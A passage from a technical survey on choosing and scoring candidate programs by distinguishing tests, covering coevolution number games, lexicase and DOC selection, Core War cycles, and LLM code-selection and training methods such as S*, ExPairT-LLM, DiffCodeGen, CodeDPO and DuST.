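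The hardest experiment used compare-on-one with five coordinates and mutations that tended to make things worse. Each mutation changed two coordinates by amounts between −0.15 and 0.05, and each of the two had a one-in-four chance of rising, so six in seven mutations that raised at least one coordinate lowered the other.

All four methods in this experiment scored tests by the distinctions they made, but only DELPHI and a variant of it kept improving on every coordinate. Both let a test be replaced only by one of its own offspring that dominated it. The other two methods neglected some coordinates and got worse on them. To improve on every coordinate, the algorithm therefore had to keep tests of different abilities as well as reward tests for revealing differences.

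De Jong and Pollack also report that accepting any non-dominated candidate could make the population worse. For example, of the earlier programs, P4 is right on inputs 0 and 1, while P3 is right only on input 2. P4 doesn't dominate P3, so a rule that accepts any non-dominated candidate could replace P4 with P3, and the population could lose two abilities and gain only one.

But requiring dominance can stall the search. In a later experiment, de Jong rounded every coordinate down to a multiple of 0.25 before testing. A mutation could raise a coordinate by at most 0.1, so a candidate might need three successful mutations before any test could detect the change. DELPHI stopped making progress because it rejected the intermediate candidates.

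De Jong's alternative keeps every test that has proved useful and accepts a new candidate unless an archived candidate does at least as well on every one of those tests. In 50 runs with three coordinates, it progressed steadily on both the rounded and the original problem, although more slowly than DELPHI on the original. Without the archive, the same search got worse. Accepting non-dominated candidates is thus safer when old tests are kept to expose lost abilities, but the archive of tests keeps growing. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, likewise attribute cycling to the lack of a stable reference for evaluation, and keep one reference opponent across generations.

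### Rewarding difficult tests and informative tests

*A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2007) compared four ways of scoring candidate solutions on a problem with few enough tests to check them all. Each candidate was a rule for updating a row of nine cells that are on or off. The aim was to turn the whole row on if most cells started on, and off otherwise. The tests were the 2⁹ = 512 possible starting rows. Coevolution used 64 of them at a time, with 100 candidates.

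The scoring methods were:

- **Average score:** A candidate's score is the share of tests it passes, and a test's score is the share of candidates that fail it.
- **Weighted score:** A candidate gets more credit for passing a test that few others pass, and the scores of tests are also weighted.
- **Average informativeness:** The average score counts for 70%, and the number of distinctions for 30%.
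- **Weighted informativeness:** This works the same way, but a distinction earns less if many tests make it.

The fourth method reduces the reward for copying tests. If ten tests separate the same two candidates, each gets a tenth of the credit. But copies still get the 70% of the reward that depends on difficulty.

That 70% can also favor useless tests. Suppose a test gets full marks for distinctions if it splits the candidates evenly and zero if it separates none. Under average informativeness, the even split scores 0.65, while a test that everyone fails scores 0.70. The highest possible score, about 0.75, goes to a test that 79% of candidates fail. Under the plain average score, a test that everyone fails would score highest.

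Weighted informativeness produced the best candidates over ten runs of 200 generations. It improved as quickly per generation as a search that ran all 512 tests, while running only an eighth as many. The other three methods improved more slowly per generation, but all four beat the full search for the same number of test runs.

The p-values comparing weighted informativeness with the other methods were all below 10⁻⁶³. They greatly overstate the evidence because Yo and de Jong treated each generation as a separate observation, even though the results of successive generations are closely related and each method had only ten independent runs.

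Yo and de Jong also measured how closely scores on the current tests correlated with scores on all 512 tests. The correlation was high at first, when the tests were a random sample, and fell as the tests evolved. It stayed highest under weighted informativeness. Tests chosen to separate the current candidates can thus become a poor guide to how often a candidate is right overall.

The results differed when the task was to evolve programs that detect an odd number of "true" values among six inputs. Weighted informativeness was still the best of the four methods, but the search that ran every test did better, and the other three methods hardly differed. Yo and de Jong mention work in progress on a multi-objective version, which would use performance and informativeness without adding them into one score.

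### What number games leave out

Evaluation is easier in these simulations than it is for real programs because the tests are never wrong. The simulations also use two to five abilities, each with its own coordinate, but nobody knows how many separate abilities a programming task involves. One change to a program can affect thousands of inputs at once, and a language model that rewrites a program doesn't take small random steps.

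Most number games also differ from programming tasks in having no best candidate, because the coordinates can rise forever. A programming task usually has correct solutions, and no true witness can count against a correct program. A search that accepts a new program only on true witnesses would therefore never replace a correct one, whereas Funes and Pujals's algorithm moves away from its best point.

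Number games also can't show how often cycles occur among real programs, because the designer's rule sets their frequency in the game. Mathematical results on running time are similarly limited. *CoEAs on impartial combinatorial games* lists only three problem settings that earlier proofs for coevolution covered, all abstract games or benchmarks.

### Keeping programs with rare abilities

Genetic programming is closer to practice. It evolves programs by mutating and combining them, and usually selects them by counting the tests they pass. This can discard a program that has a rare ability but passes few tests, even though combining it with another program might produce a better one.

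Lexicase selection applies the tests one at a time instead of adding up the results. To choose each parent for a new program, it shuffles the tests and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first. It then applies the next test to the survivors, and continues until one candidate remains or the tests run out. With P1, P4, P5 and P6 on inputs 0, 1 and 2, it chooses P4, P5 and P6 a third of the time each and never chooses P1.

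Now suppose the candidates are P4, P5, P6 and the program that always returns 9, and the tests are inputs 0 to 3. The program that always returns 9 passes only input 3, and a pass count would rank it last. But no other candidate passes input 3, so lexicase selection chooses this program whenever that input comes first, which happens a quarter of the time.

Lexicase selection has no protection against copied tests. If the test pool for P4, P5 and P6 contains inputs 0 and 1 once each and input 2 ten times, P4 wins only if 0 and 1 both come before all ten copies of 2 in the random order. Its chance of winning drops from 33% to about 1.5%.

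Krawiec and Liskowski (2015), in *Automatic Derivation of Search Objectives for Test-Based Genetic Programming*, instead use a method called DOC, which sorts tests into at most four groups, putting tests on which the current programs behave alike together. A program's score for each group, called a derived objective, is the share of that group's tests it passes. DOC then selects programs by dominance on these scores. This makes more pairs comparable but can hide a witness. In their example, program c passes tests 1, 3 and 4, while d passes only test 2. With groups {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5}, c scores 100% and 33%, and d scores 0% and 33%. Program c now dominates d, although d passes test 2 and c fails it.

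Krawiec and Liskowski tried DOC on 15 small tasks in logic and algebra, with 30 runs per task, and found that it produced specialists. One task was to decide whether one three-bit number is smaller than another. A program that checks only whether the first number's leading bit is 0 and the second's is 1 identifies 16 of the 28 cases in which the answer is yes. It correctly answers no in all 36 cases in which the answer is no, so it passes 52 of the 64 tests with very little code.

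Two variants, DOC-P and DOC-D, give each program a single score meant to favor balanced programs. DOC-P multiplies the shares of tests the program passes in each group, and DOC-D multiplies the numbers of tests passed. Under both, a program that fails every test in one group scores zero. Implicit fitness sharing, an older method, splits the reward for each test among all programs that pass it. The table gives each method's average rank by success rate over the 15 tasks, where lower is better.

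| Method | Four methods, 500 programs | Four methods, 1,000 programs | Six methods, 500 programs | Six methods, 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOC-D | – | – | 1.70 | 2.43 |
| DOC-P | – | – | 2.43 | 2.20 |
| DOC | 1.93 | 1.76 | 3.63 | 3.10 |
| Implicit fitness sharing | 2.20 | 2.33 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Random groups of tests | 2.50 | 2.60 | 4.33 | 4.50 |
| Pass count | 3.36 | 3.30 | 5.33 | 5.10 |

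Counting passes came last in every comparison. Random groups did better, so some of DOC's advantage may come from using several scores, or from the selection method that goes with them, rather than from finding meaningful groups. With 500 programs, DOC-D was significantly better than the pass count, random groups and the original DOC, but not significantly better than implicit fitness sharing.

Small differences between the ranks mean little. Within a generation, all programs are scored on the same groups, so DOC-D's score is DOC-P's score times a constant. Both variants choose parents by comparing scores in small random subsets of programs, and a constant factor doesn't change which program wins. The gap between their ranks, 1.70 and 2.43, is therefore probably due to chance.

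A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are compared. With 500 programs, DOC ranks ahead of implicit fitness sharing when four methods are compared, but behind it when DOC-P and DOC-D are added. Ranking the selection methods this way therefore violates Arrow's condition that the order of two candidates should not depend on which others are included.

### Cycles among programs in Core War

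Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, counted cycles among programs that a language model wrote for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Each program's opponents act as its tests, but a battle has no right or wrong output, and its result can depend on where the programs start in memory. There may be no program that beats all the others, so the strongest programs can belong to a cycle.

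In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modified programs to defeat a single opponent, with a separate run for each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting programs defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but on average each defeated or tied with only 27.9%. The joint figure is generous, since a human-written program counts toward it if any one of the 294 evolved programs defeats or ties with it.

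Kumar and colleagues then ran the search over several rounds, starting from 96 human-written programs. In each round, the model evolved a new program to defeat earlier winners. In one version, the new program had to defeat only the previous winner, while in the full version it had to defeat all earlier winners, up to ten. The full version produced 77% fewer three-program cycles among the winners.

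If each run compared 11 programs, they formed 165 groups of three. At most 55 of these groups, or a third, can be cycles at once, although Richter gives the total number of groups as the maximum. By this rough calculation, at most about 8% of the groups can have been cycles after a 77% reduction.

The reduction doesn't mean that Core War itself became less cyclic. In any cycle of three winners, the newest program must lose to one of the two older ones, and the full version trains each new program to avoid such losses. If this training always succeeded, the winners would form no cycles, even if many other programs still could.

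Kumar and colleagues also tested the winners against 317 human-written programs not used in the search. In every version, the average share of these programs that a winner defeated or tied with rose over the rounds. This included the version that used only the previous winner, which produced the most cycles. The programs improved despite the cycles, as in Watson and Pollack's number game.

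## Experiments on choosing among programs written by language models

A language model that fails a programming task on its first attempt often solves it on a later one. Someone with ten or twenty attempts therefore needs a way to pick a correct one, usually without knowing the right outputs. Three recent systems do this by running the attempts on inputs for which the programs' outputs differ. The developers measured how often the chosen program was correct. Their results show a lot about how much such inputs help, but little about how often the comparisons conflict.

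### A new input for every pair

In S∗, the system that Li and colleagues built, a language model first writes 16 programs for a task. The benchmarks they used supply a few public tests, each with its right output, and many hidden tests that decide whether a program counts as correct. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the averages are about 2 public and 202 hidden tests per problem. The model revises each program up to twice after seeing how it did on the public tests. The selection then works as follows:

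1. A language model writes some inputs, and the system runs every program on them.
2. Programs that give the same outputs form a cluster.
3. For each pair of clusters, the system draws one program from each, and the language model writes new inputs meant to distinguish the two.
4. The system runs both programs on the new inputs. The language model looks at the outputs and picks the better program, whose cluster gets a point.
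5. The system returns a random program from the cluster with the most points.

This is Copeland's rule without half points, because the model must always name a winner. Since the deciding inputs differ for each pair, the wins can form a cycle even if every verdict is correct.

Suppose the candidates are P4, P5 and P6, and the first inputs are 0 and 2. P4 outputs 0 and 2, P5 outputs 2 and 6, and P6 outputs 0 and 6, so each program is in its own cluster. If the deciding inputs then produce the cycle described earlier, each cluster gets one point. The published algorithm has no rule for ties, so the choice among the three is arbitrary. Adding the correct program P7 would break the tie, because P7 would win all three of its comparisons.

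That protection applies to single programs, but S∗ compares clusters. If the system first runs the programs only on input 0, P4, P6 and P7 all return 0 and share a cluster, while P5 returns 2. The system might then draw P4 to represent its cluster and compare it with P5 on input 2, where P5 is right and P4 is wrong. P4's cluster would lose even though it contains the correct program. Even if that cluster wins, S∗ returns one of its programs at random, and two of the three are faulty.

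### Where the gains of S∗ come from

Li and colleagues tested S∗ on 511 problems from LiveCodeBench, another set of competition problems. Twelve language models wrote the programs, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, chose between them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for five of the 12 models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | R1-Distill 32B | o1-mini |
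|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 29.4 | 47.4 | 40.9 | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| One attempt, then debugging | 39.9 | 59.5 | 51.7 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Majority vote among 16 attempts | 40.5 | 55.9 | 46.6 | 75.8 | 81.6 |
| S∗ | 54.4 | 70.1 | 61.3 | 85.7 | 85.3 |

S∗ came first for all 12 models. Its advantage doesn't depend much on having a stronger model choose. When each of the six Qwen2.5-Coder models chose between its own programs, the scores fell by only 0.4 to 3.0 points.

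However, the table doesn't show how much the pairwise comparisons contributed. The majority vote used many attempts but no debugging, and the debugging baseline used only one attempt. S∗ debugged many attempts and also chose among them in a new way. Li and colleagues credit selection with 13.1 of the 19.8 points that S∗ added for the 14B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, but they measured this against a single debugged program. Discarding the attempts that fail a public test could account for much of that gain.

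A separate experiment is more informative because all four methods started from programs that had passed the public tests. It used eight attempts per problem and a different set of LiveCodeBench problems, which Li and colleagues had also used to tune the system.

| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
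| Most generated tests passed | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| Pairwise judging without running the code | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 | 55.7 |
| Pairwise judging on distinguishing inputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 57.5 |

Distinguishing inputs gave the best results for every model, but they beat the next best method by only 0.5 to 2.2 points, and Li and colleagues ran each experiment once. The averages above are calculated from the individual scores. For generated tests, Li and colleagues report an average of 53.1 instead of 55.3 and conclude that these tests do no better than a random choice. But in the individual scores, generated tests did better than a random choice for three of the four models and equally well for the fourth.

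All the programs run on the same generated tests, so ranking them by the number of tests passed cannot produce a cycle. But a language model has to predict the right output for each input, and a wrong prediction counts against correct programs. In S∗, the model only has to recognize the better of two outputs. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to this difference and to better inputs, but they didn't test the two separately. The missing experiment is to run all the programs on all the distinguishing inputs and then judge each output once.

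The preprint by Li and colleagues also reports the score a perfect selector would get on the 165 CodeContests problems, which is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.

| Model | Some candidate correct | S∗ chose a correct one | S∗ as a share of the perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 12.1% | 10.9% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 27.9% | 21.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29.7% | 21.8% | 73% |
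| GPT-4o mini | 28.5% | 23.0% | 81% |
| o1-mini | 58.2% | 48.5% | 83% |

When a correct program was available, S∗ failed to select it in 10% to 27% of cases. Since true witnesses never count against a correct program, these failures must come from wrong verdicts, clusters that mix correct and faulty programs, or inputs that don't distinguish the two.

On the remaining problems, which made up 42% to 88% of the total, depending on the model, every candidate was faulty, so a cycle among the candidates could not affect the score.

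### A tournament on shared inputs

ExPairT-LLM, by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, also uses Copeland's rule, but every comparison in a round uses the same inputs. It sends a language model two kinds of query. In a pairwise membership query, the model receives the task, some inputs and two lists of outputs, and must choose the list that suits the task better. In a pairwise equivalence query, it receives two programs and must return an input on which they differ, if there is one.

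The system starts with five inputs and sorts the programs into clusters by their outputs. It then asks a membership query for every pair of clusters and keeps the cluster with the most wins. To check whether this cluster mixes different programs, it asks equivalence queries about the cluster's first program and each of the others. If a proposed input does make two programs differ, the system replaces the previous inputs with it and starts a new round within the cluster. When the system finds no more differences, it returns the first program.

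These rounds address the problem of mixed clusters in S∗, and the shared inputs remove one cause of cycles. If a judge always preferred the list with more correct outputs, its preferences would match a ranking by number of correct outputs. Cycles can still arise when the lists are equally good, as with P4, P5 and P6 on inputs 0, 1 and 2, or equally bad, because the judge must still pick one.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the system returns a correct program if the judge makes no mistakes, at least one candidate is correct, and every program is deterministic and always finishes. Their proof also assumes that a correct program's outputs beat any different outputs, which holds only if each input has one right answer. In the earlier task, where the output may be anything from s² to s³, P7 returns 4 on input 2, while P5 and P6 return 6, and both outputs are allowed. A judge that prefers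 6 therefore eliminates P7, the only correct program of the three, in the first round without making a mistake.

### How much the guarantee depends on coin flips

For a judge that makes mistakes, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen assume that the cluster with the correct program wins each comparison with probability p, that a comparison between two wrong clusters is a coin flip, and that all the verdicts are independent. With n wrong clusters, the correct one has at least a share of first place with a probability of at least

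P(X ≥ j + 2) × (1 − n P(Y > j))

for any whole number j from 1 to n − 1. X is the number of wins for the correct cluster, out of n comparisons at probability p. Y is the number of wins for one wrong cluster against the other wrong ones, out of n − 1 coin flips. If no wrong cluster has more than j such wins, none can finish with more than j + 1 points, so j + 2 wins are enough for the correct cluster. With p at 90% and 25 wrong clusters, a suitable j gives a bound of about 89%.

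On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, OpenAI's o1-mini answered membership queries correctly 87% of the time for programs written by the model CodeLlama and 96% of the time for programs written by DeepSeek-Coder. These rates were used to estimate p.

The coin flips matter as much as p because they spread the wins evenly among the wrong clusters. If one wrong cluster instead looks more plausible than the rest and beats all 24 of them, the correct cluster can finish first or tie for first only by beating this favorite and losing at most one other comparison. At the same p of 90%, the chance is 26%. With five wrong clusters, which is closer to the number in their experiments, it is 85%.

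A favorite of this kind seems likely when a task description is easy to misread in a particular way. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because separate queries to the same model can repeat the same mistake. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen defend the assumption by pointing out that the model has no memory between queries, but within a round, every comparison that involves the correct cluster shows the judge the same inputs and the same correct outputs.

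Equivalence queries were less reliable. When one program was correct and the other wrong, o1-mini found a distinguishing input 72% of the time for CodeLlama's programs and 61% for DeepSeek-Coder's. The repeated checks make up for much of this. A missed difference causes an error only if the first program in the cluster is faulty, and each correct program in the cluster gives another chance to expose it. If the checks are independent and each succeeds 61% of the time, a faulty first program goes undetected at most 39% of the time with one correct program, 15% with two and 6% with three.

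### Results against B4 and CodeT

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen compared their system with two methods that also choose among existing programs. CodeT generates tests with expected outputs and favors programs that pass many tests and agree with many other programs. B4 treats both the programs and the tests as possibly wrong, and uses Bayesian statistics to infer from the table of passes and failures which programs are probably correct. Both methods run all the programs on the same tests, so neither needs pairwise wins.

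The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved with 25 candidates per task. HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, each have results for five models that wrote candidates. APPS, a large set of coding problems, has results only for Codex.

| Task set | ExPairT-LLM | B4 | CodeT | First program written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.6 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| MBPP | 81.8 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 50.0 |
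| APPS | 81.4 | 54.3 | 50.2 | 25.8 |

ExPairT-LLM did better than B4 in ten of the eleven combinations and tied in the other, even though the comparison used whichever of B4's three variants did best in each combination. But ExPairT-LLM could consult o1-mini, a reasoning model, while B4 and CodeT used tests that came with B4's published code. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of pairwise questions from the benefit of a better judge.

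In another experiment, a single reasoning model wrote the ten candidates and the inputs and judged the outputs. On LiveCodeBench, o1-mini's score rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, DeepSeek-R1's from 55.7% to 88.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71.4% to 92.9%. On 150 tasks from APPS, the gains ranged from 8.0 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.5 points for o1-mini. A model can find the right program among its own attempts even when its first was wrong.

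All these scores exclude tasks for which every candidate was correct and tasks for which none was. Earlier work on CodeT and B4 did the same. The exclusion makes sense for measuring selection, because every choice gives the same result on those tasks, but it means the percentages can't be compared with those for S∗. It also removes the tasks with no correct candidate, which are the ones where true witnesses can put the leading candidates in a cycle.

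Removing either kind of query lowered the system's average score on HumanEval. The score fell by 7.7 points without equivalence queries, and by 24.6 points when the tournament was replaced with a rule that picks the largest cluster. Much of the improvement therefore came from judging the outputs, not just from finding inputs on which the programs differ.

The system made an average of 16.1 membership queries and 9.6 equivalence queries per task, out of a possible 300 each. A single round with six clusters takes 15 membership queries, so the tournaments were probably small. Small tournaments can contain few cycles because even six clusters form only 20 groups of three, and each cluster belongs to 10 of them.

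### Choosing without a judge

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffCodeGen, a system that chooses a program without using verdicts. It starts with 18 candidate programs and spends a minute running a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs automatically, on one of them. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code. The system then runs all the candidates on those inputs and measures the distance between two candidates as the share of inputs on which they behave differently. It divides the candidates into two clusters and returns the program in the larger cluster with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster.

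Each candidate in the larger cluster has one total distance, so comparing candidates by that distance can't produce a cycle. The comparison also uses no witnesses, because the procedure doesn't establish which outputs are right. If most candidates are based on the same misunderstanding, the system chooses one of them, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

He and colleagues compared DiffCodeGen with a majority vote and with SkyCoder, a version of S∗ that doesn't use public tests. DiffCodeGen scored higher than SkyCoder for all seven models tested and higher than the majority vote for six of them. For example, DiffCodeGen scored 38.9% and SkyCoder 35.6% with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and 54.4% and 47.7% with GPT-4o mini. For the 7B model, DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens (the units of text a language model reads), while SkyCoder used 27.2 million.

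This is weaker evidence about pairwise wins than it seems. According to He and colleagues, SkyCoder compares the outputs of each pair of programs and gives both a point when the outputs match. They say this implementation comes from the official release of S∗. But the published S∗ algorithm gives a point only to the better program of each pair, and the project post by Li and colleagues describes selecting "the superior one" from the execution results. The only way to tell which description fits the released code is to read it.

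The difference matters because a count of matching outputs measures popularity. The count rises when a candidate has many copies, and it can't produce cycles when all programs run on the same inputs. If He and colleagues describe the code correctly, SkyCoder's results provide no evidence about Copeland's rule. If Li and colleagues also used that code for their experiments, the same would apply to the scores of S∗.

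The baselines raise further doubts. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, He and colleagues report 45.5% for the majority vote, while Li and colleagues report 55.9% on the same benchmark. Four of the other six majority-vote scores are identical in the two papers, even though one group reports 18 attempts and the other 16. Some of the figures may therefore come from the earlier paper instead of new runs.

In a further test, He and colleagues kept the same candidates and fuzzed inputs and changed only the method of choosing. GPT-4.1 mini either rated each program from 1 to 10 or compared 54 of the 153 possible pairs. It judged each of the 54 pairs in both orders, and each program got half a point if the two verdicts disagreed. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved over two runs.

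| Model that wrote the programs | Clustering | Individual ratings | Pairwise judging | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 86.6 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

Once the outputs were available, pairwise judging had no consistent advantage over individual ratings, which can't form a cycle, and it used about seven times as many tokens. For programs written by GPT-4.1 nano, both methods did better than clustering, possibly because the judge was a stronger model. The fuzzed inputs were not chosen to separate particular pairs, so the experiment doesn't test the targeted inputs that S∗ uses.

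Newer models have superseded all the models in these experiments. Codex and CodeLlama are several generations old, and even GPT-5 nano dates from 2025. GPT-5 nano solved 88.5% of one LiveCodeBench set on its first attempt and 91.2% with DiffCodeGen, which leaves little room to compare methods of choosing. A more capable judge may also predict outputs well enough to remove the main weakness of generated tests. The scores are a poor guide to how much S∗ or ExPairT-LLM would add today, but the reasons their comparisons can form cycles don't depend on the model.

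### Cycles from the judge and cycles from the inputs

A language model's verdicts can form a cycle even when the inputs stay the same, which researchers call non-transitivity. *ELSPR* (2025) cites findings that even GPT-4 shows substantial non-transitivity, and notes that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates had limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also studies this problem. The evaluations that *ELSPR* discusses, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, ask a judge to compare whole responses to a question. One response may be clearer and another more complete, so the judge can switch criteria between comparisons. A judge has less room to do this when comparing program outputs, such as 5 and 6 for the length of "Banana", so rates of non-transitivity for general responses may not carry over.

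Judge error can still produce many cycles among programs. Suppose there are one correct cluster and two wrong ones, and the assumptions that Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen make still hold. A cycle occurs if the correct cluster beats one wrong cluster, which beats the other wrong cluster, which beats the correct one. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p)/2, where p is the judge's accuracy, so the total probability is p(1 − p). At the measured accuracies of 87% and 96%, it is 11.3% and 3.8%.

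Such a cycle contains a correct program, which is impossible when every win is a true witness between single programs. Researchers can check for this on benchmarks with hidden tests. If a recorded cycle contains a program known to be correct, at least one verdict in it was wrong, or a faulty program stood in for its cluster. A researcher would need a trusted reference solution to check each output in cycles that contain only faulty programs. If every recorded win is a true witness, the cycle comes from using different inputs for different pairs.

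The remaining cycles come from judges choosing between two wrong outputs. A better judge wouldn't prevent these, because neither choice is right. Letting the judge answer "both are wrong" would prevent them if it used that answer consistently. He and colleagues reverse the order of the outputs, which detects verdicts that depend on position but not a stable preference for one wrong output over another.

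The papers on S∗, ExPairT-LLM and DiffCodeGen report success rates, but not the number of cycles or of pairs with mutual witnesses. Cycle counts from Core War can't replace these figures because they aren't based on whether outputs are right or wrong. The closest figures come from DiffCodeGen, where He and colleagues divided 18 programs written by GPT-4.1 nano into two clusters. The larger cluster held at least 90% of the programs on 293 of 511 tasks. This suggests that one pattern of behavior often dominates, but the clusters measure agreement, not correctness, so they don't show how many of the programs that disagree are incomparable.

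## Experiments that use witnesses as a training reward

A wrong verdict affects one task when a system such as S∗ is choosing between programs, but if the verdict is used to train a model, it also changes what the model does on later tasks. Training shifts the model towards whatever earns the most reward, so a scoring rule that worked on the original model's output can stop working as the output changes. Researchers have used test results to train models that write programs, judge programs or write tests.

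### Turning test results into preference pairs

Most of these methods run all the programs for a task on the same tests, so ranking by pass count can't produce a cycle. They still need a rule for two programs that each pass a test the other fails.

The strictest rule compares only programs that pass every test with programs that fail at least one. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write tests and a reference solution for each task, and threw out tests that the solution failed. Depending on the dataset, 42% to 64% of the output passed this check, leaving three to five tests per task. The model being trained then wrote at least 20 programs per task. Programs that passed every test became the preferred examples, and the rest became the rejected ones. The researchers dropped tasks for which no program passed every test.

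In every pair built this way, the preferred program dominates the rejected one on the tests. P4, P5 and P6, which are right on inputs {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {0, 2} respectively, would produce no pairs. *PLUM* describes this rule in its text, but its published pseudocode adds a program to the preferred set for each test it passes and to the rejected set for each test it fails. Taken literally, the pseudocode would put all three programs in both sets.

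Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, also accept pairs in which neither program passes every test. The preferred program has to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate has to be more than 40 percentage points higher than the other's. The other program has to pass at least one test, because programs that pass none often have only a small syntax error or a missing package. With 16 programs and about 16 tests per question, the rule gave around 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions.

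This rule can force an order on programs with mutual witnesses. Suppose A passes 13 of 16 tests, and B passes 6, including the three that A fails. A has ten witnesses and B has three, but the label records only a win for A. Under the thresholds, the winner always has more than three times as many witnesses as the loser. The loser's witnesses make up less than 20% of the tests, since the winner fails fewer than that, and the winner's witnesses exceed the loser's by more than 40% of the tests. The rule also excludes some clear cases. If one program passes every test and another passes 70%, the first dominates on those tests, but its lead is too small for the pair to be included.

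Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, give more weight to tests that good programs pass. A model writes 15 programs and 15 tests per task, and each starts with a score of 1. In each of ten rounds, a program's new score is

0.15 × its old score + 0.85 × the total score of the tests it passes.

Tests gain from the programs that pass them in the same way. Pairs with equal or very similar scores are dropped.

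P4, P5 and P6 tie under this rule if the tests are inputs 0, 1 and 2. Adding P1, which is right only on input 0, raises that test's score and therefore the scores of P4 and P6. P5 then scores about 17% lower than they do. If the filter keeps that gap, the model learns to prefer P4 to P5 only because a worse program gave the same output as P4 on input 0. Adding copies of P1 would widen the gap.

*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains on programs joined to tests. The preferred example is the program that passes the most tests, followed by the hardest test it passes. The rejected example combines the easiest test that at least one program fails and the weakest program that fails that test. With P4, P5 and P6, all the programs and tests are tied, so the result depends on how ties are broken. If the first item listed wins and the tests are in the order 0, 1, 2, listing P4 first makes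 P4 preferred and P5 rejected. Listing P5 first makes P5 both preferred and rejected, with different tests.

### How much the pairing rule matters

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared their weighted score with simpler rules. They first measured how well each rule ranked programs by their true accuracy on HumanEval, then trained DeepSeekCoder-1.3B on the resulting pairs. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks solved.

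| Rule for building pairs | Rank correlation with true accuracy | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 0.86 | 42.1 | 61.4 |
| Number of tests passed | 0.77 | 37.2 | 58.4 |
| Passes every test or not | 0.61 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Random order | – | 21.3 | 48.9 |
| No preference training | – | 31.5 | 57.4 |

On HumanEval, the weighted score leads the pass count by eight of 164 tasks. Some of this lead may come from extra data, since 42.1% is also the score reported for the full method, which includes pairs that teach the model to write faster programs.

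Training on random pairs left the model much worse than no preference training, so an arbitrary order can do harm. But the random pairs also put some faulty programs above correct ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm of ordering incomparable programs.

The strict rule probably did poorly because some tests were wrong. If 5% of tests are wrong, independently of each other, a correct program passes all 16 only 44% of the time. It passes more than 80% of them, as the rule in *ACECODER* requires, about 99% of the time. A strict rule therefore needs reliable tests. It worked better with tests from GPT-4 in *PLUM*, where the average score of CodeQwen-1.5 on four benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 79.6%.

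### Training a model to rank its own programs

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, use comparisons to train a model as a judge, and then check whether it has also become better at writing programs. Their method, DuST, works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 programs for each of about 10,000 competition problems.
2. The system runs the programs and labels each one correct if it passes every test.
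3. It divides the programs into groups of four and keeps the groups that contain both correct and incorrect programs.
4. The model ranks the programs in a group without seeing the labels. Its reward is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which it puts the correct program higher.

Jiao and colleagues never compare two incorrect programs. They chose not to use pass rates because these partly reflect how many tests happen to cover a particular fault. Counting witnesses has the same problem.

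They report that, for the main model, 17.8% of the 37,000 groups had one correct program, 24.9% had two and 57.3% had three. About 13% of all pairs in these groups therefore consist of two incorrect programs. Only these pairs can have mutual witnesses on the tests, so at most 13% of the pairs were incomparable. The discarded groups in which every program failed could contain many more incomparable pairs.

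The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025 that were solved. In "best of four", the model writes four programs and picks one.

| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Best of four, before | Best of four, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
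| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8 | 49.1 | 55.0 | 59.4 |

All four models got better at writing programs, although training rewarded them only for ranking programs. After training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking did about as well with a single attempt as it had with the best of four before. Training the same model directly on whether its programs passed gave slightly lower scores, with 67.1% for one attempt and 71.4% for the best of four.

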